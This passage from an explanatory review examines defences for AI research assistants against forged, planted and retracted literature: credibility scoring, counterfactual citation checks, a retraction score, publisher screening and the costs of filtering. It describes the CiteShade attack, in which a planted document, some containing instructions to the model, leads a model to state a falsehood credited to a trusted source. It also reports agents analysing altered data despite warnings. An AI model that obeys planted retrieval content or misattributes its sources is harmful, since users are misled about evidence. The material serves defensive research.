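Neither technique solves the problem of where to get the credibility score. Hwang and colleagues argue that scores based on a model's own knowledge defeat the purpose of retrieval, which is to supply what the model doesn't know. A model can reject the claim that 5G networks cause COVID-19 because it has read a great deal about both, but it has much less knowledge to draw on when a paper reports a new effect of an obscure microRNA.

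### When the answer credits the wrong source

Most of these defences assume that the source an assistant cites is the source of its claim. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) describes an attack in which one planted document leads the model to give a false answer and credit it to another document, which is genuine and trustworthy but doesn't support the answer. A reader who recognises the cited source may never look at the planted one.

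Guo tested six open-weight models on questions that required several documents, always leaving the correct evidence in place. Without an attack, 1% of answers contained the attacker's chosen falsehood. The strongest attack raised this to 68%, though far fewer answers also credited the intended source. The models that cited sources most readily were the most vulnerable, so more citations don't necessarily make a system more trustworthy.

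One defence is to compare each claim with its cited source. When Guo had a second model do this, it wrongly rejected 59% of citations in answers produced without any attack. Many errors involved sentences such as "this information comes from source 2", which make no factual claim to check.

A more accurate checker still wouldn't solve the main problem. It could establish that the cited document doesn't support the claim, but it couldn't identify the document the claim came from. If the assistant then looked for a better citation, it might find the planted document and keep the false answer.

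Guo proposes a counterfactual defence that removes one source at a time, runs the model again and measures the source's influence by how much the probabilities of the model's possible answers change. It then subtracts the cited source's influence from the largest influence of any source. The result should be close to zero if the model cited the source it relied on.

Suppose an answer cites source 2. Removing source 1 changes the answer's probabilities by 0.1, removing source 2 changes them by 0.3 and removing source 3 changes them by 4.2. The gap between source 3 and the cited source is 4.2 − 0.3 = 3.9, so the system flags the answer, deletes source 3 and has the model answer again. In the experiments, about 40% of the flagged answers became correct after this step.

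| Planted document | False answers crediting the trusted source, before and after | Share caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains instructions to the model | 13% → 3% | 77% | 6% |
| Reads like ordinary reference text | 13% → 7% | 46% | 15% |

Each row is based on only 100 questions, so the percentages are rough. The second row is more relevant to forged scholarship, because a fake paper doesn't need to contain instructions. An attacker who knew about the defence quoted the trusted source in the planted document, which raised the rate from 13% to 21% before the defence and from 7% to 12% after it.

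The method also works poorly on models that cite loosely even when nobody is attacking them. On two such models, it either caught nothing or raised false alarms on 28 to 45% of answers. It also can't detect an ordinary paper-mill article. If the assistant relies on the article and cites it, the cited source did produce the answer, so the gap is zero.

### Scoring assistants on retracted papers

Developers can't improve a safeguard that nobody measures, so Chauhan proposes a score for how an AI system handles retractions:

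R = 1 − U ÷ max(1, C)

U is the number of citations that use a retracted paper as support without mentioning its retraction. C is the number of citations that support a claim. The "max" keeps the divisor at 1 or more, which avoids dividing by zero when a report has no supporting citations.

Suppose a report on sleep has 25 citations that support its claims. Three are to retracted papers, and the report mentions only one of the retractions. U is then 2, and the score is 1 − 2/25 = 0.92. Discussing a retracted paper as a cautionary tale does not lower a report's score.

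The score uses public data from Crossref and Retraction Watch, so anyone could calculate it. But retractions are so rare that a system citing broadly from the literature might score about 0.998 without checking anything, because only one citation in 500 would count against it. Chauhan therefore considers the score most informative on contested or fraud-prone subjects. A developer would learn much more from a test on microRNAs and cancer than from one on medicine as a whole.

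A report also gets a perfect score of 1 if it has no citations, or if it cites only fraudulent papers that nobody has retracted. The score would be a useful minimum requirement for a research agent, but it doesn't measure whether the agent's sources are sound.

### Stopping forgeries before they spread

Checks by publishers and repositories protect every assistant at once, and publishers can use evidence that an assistant never gets. A publisher knows which email addresses submitted a paper, who suggested the reviewers and how many similar manuscripts arrived that week, and it can demand the raw data. For example, submission emails exposed the Tanu.pro paper mill through a pattern that the published papers wouldn't have revealed.

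Publishers already screen some submissions for mill templates, plagiarism and reused images. At the three journals that use Scancar and colleagues' classifier, a flag prompts an editor to look closer, so a false alarm does little harm. An honest author may lose a few days but can answer the editor's questions. If an AI assistant quietly excludes a paper, however, its author probably won't know and has no one to appeal to.

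Preprint servers have less time and money for this work. Since January 2026, a new submitter to arXiv has needed either a personal endorsement or both an institutional email address and authorship of an earlier arXiv paper in the same field. arXiv also restricts review papers in computer science. These rules make fake papers harder to upload, and Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that forgers can now alter datasets more easily. But the rules apply to authors and types of paper, not individual references, and Zhao and colleagues found that most invented references still get past arXiv's moderators. Looking up every reference at submission would catch many of them, and the author, unlike a later reader, could explain the false alarms.

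For data, Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties certify that datasets are real. The issuer could attach a digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone changes the file. An agent could then check in a fraction of a second whether a copy of a government survey has been altered, without having to judge the statistics.

The signature would prove who issued the data and that nobody had changed it since. It wouldn't prove that the issuer had collected the data honestly, so its value would depend on how well someone had inspected the collection. Most existing datasets have no signature. Until that changes, an agent that rejected unsigned data could use very little of what exists, and one that accepted it would have little protection from a forger who presented altered data as a new study.

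### What the checks cost

A retraction lookup needs one query, so it hardly delays an answer. More ambitious defences take longer. With ten documents, ReliabilityRAG needs up to ten separate answers and 45 comparisons before writing the final answer. Guo's defence runs the model four times for three sources and would need 21 runs for 20 sources, though a faster version tests only the most suspect sources. These delays might be acceptable for a research report that takes half an hour, but not in a chat.

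False alarms are the larger drawback, and they add up over a long report. If a check wrongly flagged 2% of sound sources, a report with 30 sound sources would have a 45% chance of losing at least one. The loss may not matter if other sources report the same finding, but it matters a great deal if the missing source is the only trial in children or the only one to report a dangerous side effect. Systems that favor sources that agree with each other are especially likely to lose such a source, because an important new result often contradicts older ones.

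The losses would also fall unevenly. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave documents of unknown origin a weight of 0.35 and blogs 0.50. An honest paper in a journal the system didn't recognise could therefore rank below a blog post on the same subject. Classifiers can be biased in the same way, as Pub-Guard-LLM was against low-ranked journals.

Provenance checks are likely to hurt authors in poorer countries most. Many of them publish in local journals that the big commercial indexes don't cover, and they may never have had a famous co-author, but their papers may contain the best evidence on a local crop or disease. Paper mills also sell heavily in some of these countries, so a filter that used an author's country might improve its measured accuracy while treating honest researchers there unfairly.

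Suppose a subject has 1,000 papers, 200 of them from a country where 30% of papers are fake. Of the 800 from elsewhere, 5% are fake. An assistant that excluded every paper from that country would avoid 60 fakes but lose 140 genuine papers. The share of fakes would fall from 10% to 5%, with 40 fakes remaining.

Such exclusions could also reinforce themselves, because if assistants stopped showing work by new authors, fewer people would read and cite it, and its low citation counts would then seem to justify leaving it out. This would benefit established researchers and anyone able to buy citations. A strict prestige filter would still admit the forgeries that best imitated prestige, such as the bought papers in IEEE proceedings.

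Studies of credibility-aware retrieval mostly report the share of questions a system answers correctly. That share could rise even if the system discarded every paper from small journals, because popular questions usually have other good sources. Developers should also report which sound papers their filters reject, broken down by journal, country and the author's experience.

### Remove the source or show its status?

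A model can't be misled by a document that a strict filter has removed. Warnings are less dependable. The persona in Gyevnár and colleagues' experiment made agents more suspicious, but they still analysed the altered data in 81% of runs. AI reviewers in the BadScientist study often raised concerns about a fabricated paper and then gave it a passing score. Several assistants summarised a paper stamped "RETRACTED" without mentioning the stamp. When an agent feeds its results to other software, there may be no person to read a warning.

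Removing a paper from search results doesn't remove what the model learned about it in training. Without search, a model may recall a famous study but not its retraction. If a filter hides both the paper and its retraction notice, the assistant could still repeat the finding from memory. Showing the notice would let the assistant take the retraction into account.

Users sometimes need to see a retracted paper. A patient who has read about a retracted trial wants to know what happened to it, and a blank result could look like a failed search. Some retractions concern authorship or plagiarism and don't settle whether the finding is true. A visible status lets the user ask why the paper was retracted and lets an author or librarian notice when the status is wrong.

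Chauhan proposes that AI science systems come with a "corpus card", a short description of the literature they draw on. It would state whether the developer had removed retracted papers or only flagged them, and whether the system's own reports could later be fed back to it as apparently independent evidence. Users would then at least know how the literature had been filtered.

The strength of the evidence against a source should decide between the two policies. A retraction for unreliable data, a reference that several databases contradict or a known hijacked web address is specific enough that an assistant should not use the source as support. The assistant should still explain the problem if the user asks about that source. An unfamiliar journal, a new author or a high score from a classifier justifies only a further search. If that search finds nothing, the assistant can tell the user,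 for example, that the claim comes from one small trial and that it found no other study confirming it.
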